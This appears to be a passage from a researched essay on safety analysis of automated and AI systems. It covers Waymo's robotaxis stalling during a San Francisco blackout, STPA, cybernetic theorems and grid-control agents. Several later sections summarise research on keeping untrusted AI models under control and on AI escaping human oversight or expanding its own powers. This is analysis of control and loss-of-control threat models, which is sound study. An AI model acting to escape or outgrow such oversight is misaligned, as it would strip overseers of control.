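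Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

### Why the cars needed an answer

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment as a precaution, and writes that they worked during smaller outages. They protect against the software mistaking a working signal hidden by glare or a truck for a dark one. A car that then treated the signal as a four-way stop could drive through a red light.

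The remote workers answer questions but do not steer, and the software can reject their advice. Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between cars and staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later blamed the number of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

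Nobody outside the industry can check how overloaded the staff were. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on an inquiry into seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo did say publicly that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Markey's office concentrated on transmission delays, which average 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American staff and 250 for those overseas. Such delays can matter when a scene changes quickly, but not when a car waits several minutes for someone to become free.

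### A hypothetical queue

Suppose 800 cars each send four requests an hour, or 3,200 altogether. If 30 workers take a minute over each request, they can answer 1,800 an hour, so the backlog at first grows by 1,400 an hour. The growth slows because a waiting car doesn't reach another junction and sends no new requests. If *n* cars are waiting, the others send 4(800 − *n*) requests an hour, which equals 1,800 when *n* is 350. The queue therefore settles at 350 cars, each standing still for about 12 minutes, and gets most of the way to that level within half an hour.

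| Case | Cars | Requests per moving car per hour | Answers per hour | Cars standing still | Wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 800 | 4 | 1,800 | 350 | 12 |
| Half the requests | 800 | 2 | 1,800 | 26 | 1 |
| Half the cars | 400 | 4 | 1,800 | 25 | 1 |
| A third fewer staff | 800 | 4 | 1,200 | 500 | 25 |

Doubling the requests per car from two to four multiplies the number of stationary cars by more than 13. This would explain how a procedure could work well in every small outage but fail in a large one. The starting case would produce more long stops in one hour than Waymo recorded in eleven hours, so the real overload was milder or shorter.

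The example also leaves out how stationary cars affect each other and other traffic. A blocked junction creates new situations that the software may need help with, and each takes longer to resolve. Requests also continue after the service is suspended, because cars heading to a depot still have to cross dark junctions. That may be why the city's reports peaked after 6 pm.

### What requisite variety adds

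The remote staff seem at first to have had enough distinct responses to satisfy Ashby's law, since "proceed" and "wait" cover most questions about a dark signal. But they could give only 30 answers a minute in the example, while about 53 requests arrived. If each request is equally likely to need either answer, independently of the others, it contributes one bit of variety. The logarithmic form of the law then gives

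*V*(*E*) ≥ 53 − 30 = 23 bits per minute

The backlog of unresolved requests initially grows by at least 23 a minute, or about 1,400 an hour. Ashby drew the same connection when he argued that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a communication channel allows.

However, the requests were not independent, because one fire had put out all the signals. If "proceed" were the right answer 95 per cent of the time, each request would carry only 0.29 bits, for a total of about 15 bits a minute. The staff's 30 answers would be enough in principle, but only if the staff stopped answering requests one by one. A single message telling all the cars about the blackout would replace most of the answers, leaving staff to deal with the exceptions.

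The law could not have predicted the event because it gives no estimate of how often the software would request help, how long each answer would take, or whether the staff or the phone network would reach its limit first. It also doesn't measure harm, since 30 unanswered requests might delay 30 passengers or one ambulance. An engineer who knew the request rate could have found the problem without cybernetics, by dividing that rate by the number of staff.

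### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, and can mark a region as blacked out. At a city hearing in March 2026, its product director said that cars with data on a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dead signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it had relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

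The regional mark removes the bottleneck, but also a check. It needs to be kept up to date, because PG&E restored power in stages over three days. In a district where power had just returned, a car with an old mark might too readily treat a hidden signal as dead. Waymo could reduce this risk by making the mark expire quickly or by cancelling it when nearby cars see working lights. It has not published how safely its cars cross dark junctions without confirmation.

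San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. It said its dispatchers had already struggled to get a useful response from the hotline during an incident in June 2025. Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the new rules to address. The city has the better argument, because power cuts are common in California and an earthquake could cause one while also damaging roads, starting fires and knocking out the phone network.

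The state commission let Waymo expand across 18 counties in August 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, 2026). In November the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after other incidents (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On 3 December the commission settled several questions about airports and the disclosure of operating areas. A Chinese news report on that decision, IT之家's *加州全票通过决议* (2026), mentions no new requirement for power cuts.

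Waymo cars also contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and Mayor Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A message about dark traffic signals would not necessarily help cars in a holiday crowd.

### An STPA of the robotaxis, for illustration

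This analysis is an illustration written after the event, not one carried out by Waymo or a regulator. The losses are deaths and injuries, including those caused by delayed help. The two hazards are that a car enters a junction when it should not, and that a car stands where it blocks others. Reducing one hazard can increase the other. The control structure has the driving software at the bottom, remote staff above it, and Waymo's incident managers above them. City dispatchers can influence the cars only through messages and the hotline. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to two commands.

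| Kind | A remote worker confirms that a car may proceed | Waymo suspends its service |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car waits in the junction and blocks an ambulance | Cars keep collecting passengers as the queue grows |
| Given when unsafe | The car drives into the path of a fire engine | Passengers lose their transport during an evacuation |
| Wrong time or order | The answer arrives after the scene has changed | The order comes after the junctions have filled |
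| Wrong duration | Permission still applies after the signal is working again | Service resumes while many signals are still dark |

On 20 December, the confirmation was missing. Confirmation has also been given when it was unsafe, in a separate incident. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. A company that hurried its staff to shorten the queue could make such mistakes more likely.

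Several scenarios lead to the missing confirmation. The requests come from many cars at once because one event has changed all the signals. Managers have no alert for the surge, so their information about the fleet is out of date. The cars have no source of information about the district-wide power cut. City dispatchers know which car is in the way, but they are on hold. Waymo's later changes address each of these scenarios.

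Stopping in a junction is also a poor fallback. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith uses the jams to argue for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue. A stop that is acceptable for one car on a quiet street can be dangerous when hundreds of cars stop at once. The runtime assurance designs for aircraft avoid a similar problem by requiring a backup that can always bring the aircraft to a safe state.

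The table is easy to fill in with hindsight. A fair test would give analysts the design as it stood in 2024 and count how many listed a shortage of remote staff. Some probably would have listed it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the problem "should have been so, so obvious".

### Can STPA cope with a neural network?

To explain an unsafe command, an analyst asks what the controller would have to get wrong about the plant. For a conventional program, the analyst can check the code, which lists the variables the program uses. A human operator can describe what they thought was happening. In *Organising AI for safety*, a study of AI in small local grids, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) write that an AI controller's process model comes from the AI method itself. They consider it less flexible than a person's mental model, though learning gives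 it some flexibility. Nobody has written this model down, so an analyst cannot read through it to find what is missing.

Engineers using STPA can still treat the network as a closed box and identify which outputs would be unsafe in which conditions, whatever causes them. That would have been enough in San Francisco, where the weakness was in the arrangements around the network. Gazos and colleagues draw on an older theory of accidents, according to which components that serve several functions at once let trouble spread in unexpected ways. A shared pool of remote staff is such a component, and it connected hundreds of cars that otherwise drove independently. The closed-box approach cannot estimate how often the network will misjudge a signal, so engineers also need tests for that, or a monitor that limits the consequences.

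*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It argues that the steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpreting for a trained network, whose behaviour is learned. It also describes STPA as a worst-case analysis, so a long list of scenarios gives little indication of which are likely.

The list also has no natural end. Khan and Madnick recommend starting from a short list of losses and tracing every later entry back to it, which makes gaps at the top easier to see. Others have made the third step more systematic by checking each command in every combination of conditions. With 10 commands, four kinds of unsafe action and eight yes-or-no conditions, the table has 10 × 4 × 2⁸ = 10,240 entries, which software can sort through. But somebody has to choose the eight conditions, and if they leave out "many cars are sending requests at once", even a complete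 table will omit the queue.

Results therefore depend on the analyst, and good analysts are scarce. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to support it for products with machine learning. A language model can suggest conditions that a small team would overlook, though people still have to decide which suggestions matter. In the paper's method, analysts also repeat the process whenever they add a safeguard, because the safeguard changes the control structure. This advice suits Waymo's case because the confirmation request was itself a safeguard. Repeating the analysis as the fleet grew would have been an opportunity to ask who would answer all the requests.

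Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) derived a list of unsafe control actions from a published safety argument for keeping an untrusted AI model under control. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured analysis may miss, and recommends using it alongside capability tests and emergency procedures. The paper works through only one example, so it shows that STPA can be used on such systems but provides less evidence of how much it improves the analysis.

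*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the method to derive constraints for AI that might escape human control. One is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is sensible but much harder to check than a voltage limit, because developers have to infer a model's capabilities from tests that may miss some. The overseers then face the same difficulty the analyst had with the neural network, since their process model of the AI may be wrong. They also need enough people to act on what they see, though a company can at least count those people in advance.

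## Cybernetic theorems and physical analogies applied to AI in general

An overseer who acts on a wrong process model can make a system less safe. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made the stronger claim that any good regulator has to be a model of the system it regulates. Writers on AI now apply this theorem and Ashby's law of requisite variety to machines and tasks in general, without specifying a plant. Others borrow from the physics of sandpiles and phase transitions. Engineers can measure whether such an idea holds for a specified plant, but for AI in general someone first has to define the variables.

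### What the good regulator theorem proves

The theorem concerns three quantities. *S* is the state of the system, which takes each of its values with a fixed probability. *R* is the regulator's action, which may be partly random, with probabilities that depend on *S*. *Z* is the outcome, and a fixed table gives it for every pair of state and action. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy

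*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulators that reach the lowest possible entropy choose their action as a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

For the proof, suppose a grid is equally likely to have too much power, the right amount or too little. A regulator acts correctly in the last two cases, but when there is too much power it tosses a coin between lowering output, which gives 50 Hz, and doing nothing, which gives 50.1 Hz. It therefore produces 50 Hz five times in six, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so choosing to lower output every time there is too much power reduces it to zero. The same step works for any table. If a regulator sometimes takes two actions in the same state and they lead to different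 outcomes, it is not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, Conant and Ashby call the coin toss unnecessary complexity and remove it, so the regulator's action becomes a function of the state.

In the theorem, "model" means only this function, which can be constant. A circuit breaker that always opens, whatever the state of the grid, gives zero volts. The voltage has zero entropy, so the breaker qualifies as a good regulator and hence as a model of the grid. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes similar points, with a regulator that does the same thing in every state and a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so a regulator that merely passes on what it sees would count as a model too, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Conant and Ashby's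 title is broader than their theorem, since they allow that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though needlessly complex.

The title has nevertheless been influential. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) takes the theorem to mean that a good regulator contains a good approximation of the system, and applies this to AI. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the theorem as evidence of machine consciousness but accepts that regulation requires an internal model. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) objects that the definition of a model is loose enough to include systems that use no model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the premises highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

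Thayer and Overbye's copy of Grid Mind, which controlled voltage on a small grid, solved every test case without outages using only two actions. To choose between two actions, a neural network needs to distinguish only two groups of states.

### Repairs that ask more of the regulator

Wentworth's repair relies on an information bottleneck, like a note that an operator writes for the next shift without knowing which problem will come up. If the next shift only has to decide whether to open one particular line, the note can be a single word. But if, for any two different beliefs about the grid, at least one possible problem calls for different actions, the note has to distinguish all those beliefs. If it is also as short as possible, it contains exactly what the first operator's data imply about the state of the grid, in some code, and is therefore a model in a much fuller sense. The proof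 needs optimal decisions, information that arrives in two stages, a sufficiently wide choice of later problems, and storage of no more than necessary. The last condition is hard to assume for trained networks, which often have spare capacity. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result to noisy outcomes and imperfect knowledge.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to be competent at many goals instead of requiring minimal storage. The agent receives each goal as an input. Suppose researchers want to find the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to a certain next state. They let the agent choose between two goals for 100 attempts at the action: reaching that next state at most 10 times, or more than 10 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the goals, and a competent agent picks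 the likelier one. The researchers repeat the test with thresholds from 0 to 100, and the threshold at which the agent's choice changes gives an estimate of 100*P*. Doing this for every state and action reconstructs the rules of the environment from the agent's behaviour alone.

Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to *n* successive parts and succeeds at least (1 − *δ*) times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of *P* is then at most

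√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

With *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error bound for a probability of 0.1 is 0.045. For a probability of 0.001 it is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Reducing that bound to a tenth of the probability would require goals with about 222,000 parts. The theorem is therefore least informative about rare events such as line failures, which matter most to a grid operator.

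The environment must also be finite, fully visible and unchanging, and every state must be reachable from every other. A generator that can be destroyed violates the last condition. Richens and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Most learned grid controllers optimise one fixed reward and do not take new goals as inputs, so the theorem does not cover them either. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to partly visible environments and to agents that act partly at random, and reduces the number of goals an agent must master. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face, so any model must be in their memory.

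Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, weaken the definition of a model so that their theorem covers every good regulator. They start with a set of joint states that the regulator and plant never leave. For each regulator state, an observer can list the plant states that occur with it in this set and treat that list as the regulator's belief. They prove that these beliefs stay consistent as the regulator acts and receives measurements, so an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model. Even a doorstop counts as having a model, although it has only one state and its "belief" never changes. They conclude that the theorem gives designers no reason to start by building a model.

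Control theory has its own result of this kind, the internal model principle. In the simplest case, a linear controller can remove the error caused by an unknown constant disturbance only if the loop contains an integrator, which adds up past errors. Secondary control of grid frequency works this way, and its "model" of the disturbance is a single running total. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the nonlinear version requires that certain equations have smooth solutions and that any motion remaining in the plant while its output is on target is stable. Engineers can check these conditions for a turbine with known equations, but not for a language model in an office, where nobody has the equations.

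### Counting variety when people oversee AI

According to a common argument based on Ashby's law of requisite variety, overseers cannot control advanced AI because it can act in more situations, and in more ways, than they can distinguish. According to the same argument, this gap will widen as AI improves.

The size of the gap depends on whether one counts actions or outcomes. A controller that picks one of five settings for each of 49 generators has 114 bits of variety, while an operator who can only let it run or switch it off has 1 bit. If every action led to a different outcome and only one outcome were acceptable, the operator could not oversee the controller effectively. But if the operator only needs voltages to stay within limits, and switching the AI off in time hands the grid to a backup that keeps them there, those two responses are enough whatever the controller does, as in runtime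 assurance. Ashby's theorem does not apply in this case because it requires different disturbances to produce different outcomes under the same response, which is impossible with more than two disturbances and only two outcomes, acceptable and unacceptable.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can keep control of their food supply without directly controlling the AI that manages it. They can also lose control of it through disruption alone, caused by AI far below superintelligence. Requisite variety is one of four requirements for control, alongside goal-setting, a working control loop and sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts. Chin and colleagues include reaction time and physical reach in variety, as well as the number of responses. This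 broader measure is more realistic, but it gives no single total to compare. Once somebody has stated a goal, its achievement can be measured, for example as the share of hours in which a city has power.

Coarse goals make oversight easier but omit whatever the overseer did not think of, such as the wear on a grid's tap changers.

Hierarchy also reduces the number of decisions that people must handle. Suppose 100 AI systems each make one decision a minute, and 1 per cent of the decisions need a person. Overseers then handle one decision a minute, provided that a lower level identifies the exceptions. If it misses a tenth of them, 144 decisions a day that need a person will not reach one. Exceptions can also arrive at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

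Tools let overseers distinguish more cases. An operator with a power-flow program can compare 30 switching plans without calculating any by hand, but relies on the program's model of the grid. AI can also serve as such a tool, though a second AI monitor adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

The law does not rule out people overseeing an AI more complex than themselves. Applying it requires listing the disturbances, the responses and the acceptable outcomes, which is difficult for open-ended AI. Overseers may fail to recognise a bad result, and they may have no safe backup to switch to.

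### Proposals for a control theory of AI

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. The paper arranges possible controls in a stack of ten layers, from physical hardware to society. The quantities in the lower layers are ordinary ones, such as voltage and memory bandwidth. A toy example connects training with behaviour. At each training step, an update *u* and random noise *ξ* change the model's parameters *w*, and a safety score *y*, such as measured toxicity, depends linearly on them:

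*w*(next) = *w* − *u* + *ξ*,  *y* = *c* · *w* + *v*

Here *v* is noise in the score, and *c* describes how each parameter affects it. Standard methods then give the updates that keep *w* near a target *w*\*. Engineers can record the parameters, the updates and the score, but nobody knows which parameters would make a large language model safe. If engineers knew, they could install those parameters directly. The linear equation may still hold for small updates. Engineers could easily test this by estimating *c* from some updates, predicting how the next one will change the score, and comparing the prediction with the actual change.

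Stability is harder to transfer. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, note that most AI systems so far have been static. An image classifier turns a picture into a label and has no state that could return to normal after a disturbance. Some researchers therefore use "stability" to mean that performance hardly changes between data sets. A classifier that scores 95 per cent on one camera's pictures and 94 per cent on another's is stable by this measure. Lyapunov's method does not apply to this kind of stability, because it proves how a system behaves over time. Ullrich and colleagues propose new definitions for different classes of AI under the name "data control". These definitions are abstract, and the researchers leave it to later work to make them concrete for particular systems.

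Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, introduce a quantity called decision-energy density:

decision-energy density = decision rate × average impact × reach

Reach is the number of processes a decision affects. An engineer could count decisions per minute and, with some effort, reach. Impact has no unit for comparing a loan refusal with an open circuit breaker. "Energy" is a metaphor here, since nothing in the definition makes this quantity conserved.

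Shu and Wei's main theorem is that people stay in charge if AI has no authority over irreversible decisions, has no direct control of critical resources, and can expand its own powers only at a limited rate. The proof has a gap because limiting the rate of growth does not limit the total. Capacity that grows each day by 1 per cent of its original level doubles in 100 days. The proof also does not establish its conclusion, that the AI's share of control stays below the human share. The advice to protect irreversible decisions is sensible without the theorem, but it needs care in infrastructure because Shu and Wei list shutting down critical infrastructure as irreversible, and sometimes a shutdown within milliseconds prevents lasting damage.

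*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns six cybernetic laws into design principles for agents built on language models. It treats the text the model is working with as the state, the model's tool calls as actions and the results as feedback, all of which can be logged. Its version of requisite variety requires an agent to have at least as much variety as its environment, both in its possible outputs and in its internal states. Output variety is easy to count but not very informative. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has about 16,600 bits of variety in a reply of 1,000 fragments, but most of those possible replies are gibberish. The variety of the environment depends on which differences matter to the task. The paper analyses how the principles apply to code generation, computer use and automated research. Some of its advice can be tested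 without counting variety, such as repeating the original task to an agent during a long job so that it does not drift.

### Language-model assistants for power grids

Power-grid software is a good test of such principles because a simulator can show whether an answer is right. *Enabling Large Language Models to Perform Power System Simulations with Previously Unseen Tools* (Jia, Cui and Hug, 2024) tests GPT-4o on 34 tasks in DALINE, a power-flow toolbox absent from its training data. Its accuracy was 0 per cent unaided and 96 per cent inside a framework that supplied relevant documentation and guidance. The ordinary ChatGPT interface, with the whole knowledge base uploaded, reached 34 per cent.

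GPT-4o could have written the same programs in every case, so output variety does not explain the difference. The law gave no way to calculate the improvement in advance, even if one counts the documentation as an increase in the model's internal variety. The same team later added a loop that returned error messages to the model. Consistent with the feedback principle, that system succeeded in 93 per cent of tasks in DALINE and 97 per cent in MATPOWER, a widely used power-flow program.

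These were programming tasks for researchers, using a model that is now old, and answers to operators' questions may be harder to check. A program that crashes produces an error message, but one that runs with the wrong line disconnected does not. An informative trial of an operators' assistant, such as the Californian one that helps staff work through outage reports, would include some wrong answers and count how often operators acted on them.

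### Blackouts, sandpiles and network maps

Most blackouts are small, but very large ones are more common than a bell curve would predict. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found that the large ones roughly followed a power law, in which the probability of a size falls as a fixed power of that size. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, examined 211 blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002. Among those that affected more than about 230,000 customers, the probability density fell roughly as size to the power −2.3, so blackouts above a given size were about 20 times as common as those above ten times that size. Only about 60 blackouts were that large, and a log-normal distribution, which has no fixed power, fitted them about as well.

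Carreras and colleagues suggested self-organised criticality as an explanation. The standard example is a sandpile onto which sand falls grain by grain. The slope steepens until grains topple, and the pile then stays near a critical slope at which one more grain can cause an avalanche of almost any size. In their analogy, growing demand corresponds to the falling sand, line loading to the slope, an overloaded line to a toppling grain, and a blackout to an avalanche. Upgrades after blackouts reduce the loading, as gravity reduces the slope.

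Simulations based on this idea predict that preventing small blackouts can eventually make large ones more frequent, because the grid then runs closer to its limits. A learned controller could have this effect if it lets a utility carry more power on the same lines and postpone upgrades. But other mechanisms also produce power laws. *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) traces the distribution of blackout sizes to that of city sizes, which also follows a power law. The blackout record alone therefore cannot confirm the sandpile account.

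Other physicists treated the grid as a network of points and links and looked for the points whose loss would do the most damage. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested this approach in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test grid, and compared two topological measures, based only on the network's shape, with blackout sizes from a model of cascading failure. Attacks did more harm than random failures by all three measures, but the most damaging kind of attack depended on the measure. In individual simulations, the topological measures correlated only mildly with blackout size. Hines et al. concluded that purely topological measures can be misleading.

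The three-bus loop shows why a network map alone cannot identify which line failures cause overloads. Suppose the direct line can carry 100 MW, the other two can carry 70 MW each, and the city needs 90 MW. The three lines are interchangeable on the map, because removing any one leaves a chain of three buses. But if the direct line fails, the remaining lines each carry 90 MW and are overloaded. If either of the other lines fails, the direct line carries the 90 MW safely. The map leaves out reactances, limits and the positions of the power station and the city.

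### Warning signs before a collapse

Critical slowing down is a better-founded import from physics. Suppose a deviation *x* shrinks at a rate *k* while random noise of strength *σ* disturbs it:

*x*′ = −*kx* + noise

The variance of *x* is *σ*²/(2*k*), and the correlation between measurements a time *t* apart is *e*^(−*kt*). Before many kinds of collapse, *k* falls towards zero. If *k* drops from 1 to 0.1 per second, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation between measurements one second apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An operator could detect both changes without a model of the grid.

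*Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth, 2012) reports such signs in simulations and in measurements taken before the blackout of 10 August 1996 in western North America. However, a later analysis by Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2014) found that in some grid models the signs appeared only very close to the collapse, although the variance of the voltage was a consistently good warning of voltage collapse. Correlation can also change for unrelated reasons. The autocorrelation of the Swiss power imbalance fell when traders began to correct the imbalance, but this does not show that the grid had become more stable.

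A learned controller can hide the warning entirely. For example, a plant may follow *x*′ = *ax* + *u*, where the action *u* cannot exceed 3 in either direction, and the controller may have learned to raise its gain as *a* grows, so that small deviations always shrink at a rate of 2. With *a* = 1, the plant recovers from any deviation below 3. With *a* = 2, it recovers only from deviations below 1.5, because the action is too weak to correct a larger one. In normal operation with little noise, the variance and the correlation are the same for both values of *a*, but a sudden deviation of 2, which is harmless when *a* = 1, sends the plant out of control when *a* = 2.

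Other abrupt failures can occur without a gradual decline. Distribution shift can cause them, and so can protective devices that disconnect equipment at fixed thresholds. To get warning of such failures, engineers have to measure how large a disturbance the system can survive, which the small fluctuations of normal operation do not reveal.

### A Gibbs distribution for switching a grid

The blackout research suggests three tests for an idea borrowed from another field. First, each variable needs a measurable counterpart in the new system, as the slope of a sandpile has in the loading of power lines. Second, the assumptions behind the original result must hold in the new system. The network models failed this test because their measures ignored how electricity divides between lines. Third, the idea must lead to a falsifiable prediction, preferably one that rival explanations do not share.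 The power law alone could not distinguish sandpiles from city sizes, since both follow one.

A grid-switching agent from April 2026 does fairly well on this test. In statistical physics, a Gibbs distribution gives the probability of each state of a system at a fixed temperature, with low-energy states the most likely. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, by Dogoulis and Cordy, replaces energy with the predicted loading of the most heavily loaded line after a switching action:

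*p*(action) ∝ *e*^(−predicted loading/*τ*)

The parameter *τ* is analogous to temperature, and a small *τ* concentrates the probability on the safest actions. With *τ* = 0.1, three actions with predicted loadings of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times the limit get probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

A neural network trained on simulated one-step results predicts the loadings. When a line gets too close to its limit, the agent keeps the 512 permitted actions with the lowest predicted loadings, out of as many as 73,357. A second network, trained with PPO, scores these actions, and the agent adds a multiple of −loading/*τ* to each score before choosing one. Every quantity has a clear meaning on the grid, and engineers can check a predicted loading by simulating the action.

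The testable prediction was that agents with the prior would keep the grid running longer than PPO without it. Dogoulis and Cordy compared them on three simulated grids, with five test episodes for each. The last column gives the strongest agent they tested on each grid. On the two smaller grids, this was an exhaustive search that simulated every candidate action one step ahead, and on the largest it was an adaptation of the program that won the 2023 grid-operation contest.

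| Grid | PPO without prior (steps survived) | With Gibbs prior | Strongest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679.0 | 2,017.0 | 2,017.0 |
| 36 substations | 1,390.8 | 1,774.2 | 1,866.8 |
| 118 buses | 113.4 | 435.4 | 717.6 |

On the largest grid, the prior raised survival from about 13 to 50 per cent of the three-day episodes. The contest program still did much better, although it took 81 milliseconds per step compared with the agent's 32. Part of the gap may arise because the agent can take only one action at a time, while the contest rules allow several. The paper also gives the episode length for the middle grid as three days, or 864 steps, but this cannot be right because the agents there survived well over 1,000 steps on average.

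The comparison removes the shortlist and the adjusted scores together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The shortlist does not depend on the Gibbs formula, because any rule that ranks actions from lowest to highest predicted loading would select the same 512. Much of the benefit may therefore come from predicting line loading well, and little from statistical physics. Testing the agent with the shortlist alone would show what the formula adds.
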